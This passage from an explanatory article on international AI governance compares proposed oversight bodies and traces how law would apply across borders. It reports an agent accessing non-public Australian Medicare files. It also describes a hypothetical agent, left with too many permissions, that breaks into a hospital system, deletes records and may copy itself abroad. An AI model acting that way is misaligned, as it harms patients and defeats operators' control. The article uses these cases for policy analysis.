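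Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer and mentions only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

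Governments can also close a channel when they need it most. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. China and the US agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

| Proposal | Sets rules | Inspects | Attributes breaches | Punishes |
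|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel (already exists) | No | No | No, though it can assess the evidence | No |
| Guterres's framework | Principles | Independent oversight, undefined | Not specified | Not specified |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Standards | Would "enable verification" | Not specified | No; it would convene states |
| Singapore's convention | Yes | Yes, through a separate body | Incident reports could help | Undecided |
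| Paris Declaration | Common framework for evaluation | National authorities and independent evaluators | Shared incident reports could help | No |
| Scientists' body | Containment standards | Independent oversight, details open | Registry could help | No penalties in CNA's account |
| US–China channel | No | No | Could help, through warnings and explanations | No |

### Slow, captured or too broad

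A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, supports a new body but fears that the UN will get lost in procedure. At the Security Council's meeting in September, several members worried about intruding on the work of other UN agencies. The only speakers besides the member states were technology executives and Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. An institution that depends on companies for its expertise could end up with rules that suit those companies.

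The article notes that governments created both the International Energy Agency and the FATF quickly when they wanted results. It recommends first deciding what an AI body has to do, then giving it a budget and independent technical staff. It also suggests a procedure from the OECD's anti-bribery convention, under which members approve each country's assessment by consensus minus one, so a single country can't block criticism of itself, though two countries could protect each other.

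Finding suitable members would be harder. Banking supervisors from different countries can work together because they have similar jobs and powers at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or penalise companies.

Governments might also use a new body against their rivals. In November, a UN General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian resolution against the monopolisation of AI by a few companies and states. Western countries were among the opponents. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the resolution calls for wider access to the technology, excludes military uses and goes to the full Assembly in December. Many countries evidently care as much about getting AI as about containing it, so a regime that offers only restrictions may attract few of them.

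Fusco worries that broad pre-release requirements would burden small developers and delay legitimate security research. He would add duties only where a model has serious hacking ability and is likely to reach vulnerable systems. He would also make evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, which would help prevent regulatory capture.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for December 15, 2026. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build political support before a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Supporters of Singapore's convention want the Assembly to adopt a resolution to start negotiations. Fifty-eight legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in favour by November 23.

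### One agent, four countries

Agents have already crossed borders. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. In that case, a known American company controlled the agent. An invented case with an operator that is harder to deal with shows how current laws would work together.

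An American company publishes a model's weights. A consultant in Canada uses the model to run an agent on rented GPUs in Germany and leaves it working overnight with too many permissions. The agent breaks into an Australian hospital's booking system and deletes records.

The hospital can disconnect the system without asking anyone. It can find only an address in Germany in its logs. All four countries belong to the Budapest Convention, so Australian police can call a German contact point at any hour and ask for the cloud company's records to be preserved while they prepare a formal request to see them. The quickest way to stop the agent is for the cloud company to end the rental under its contract. The company can do this within minutes if it believes the hospital, but the convention does not oblige it to.

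The records lead to the consultant, whom only Canadian authorities can search or arrest. The convention requires countries to punish intentional break-ins, but the consultant was only careless, so prosecutors may have no case. The hospital could sue in Australia and then ask a Canadian court to enforce the judgment, but the consultant may be unable to pay.

The American developer has broken no federal containment rule, because none exists. The damage also falls far short of California's definition of catastrophe. The European Commission could investigate the model if the developer offers it in the EU, but damage to one Australian hospital is not obviously a systemic risk in Europe. Renting a server in Germany probably does not make the Canadian consultant subject to the AI Act. The hospital could try to sue the developer, but it would have to show that the model or its release was at fault,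 and not just the consultant's settings. In the Paris Declaration, governments recognised that the law still needs to clarify who is responsible when harm crosses borders. Of the four countries involved, only Canada signed it.

Changing one fact can make the case much easier or harder. If the consultant had used a hosted model, the American provider could have closed the account. If the operator were in Russia, which is outside the Budapest Convention, Australia would need Russia's voluntary help to identify and question them. If the agent had copied itself to a fifth country before the rental ended, the police would have to start again there.

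Shared incident reports would be the most helpful of the proposals, because they could warn other hospitals while the agent was still running. The scientists' registry would preserve a record of what went wrong, but only if someone were required to report it. None of the proposed bodies could order the German company to end the rental or make the consultant pay.
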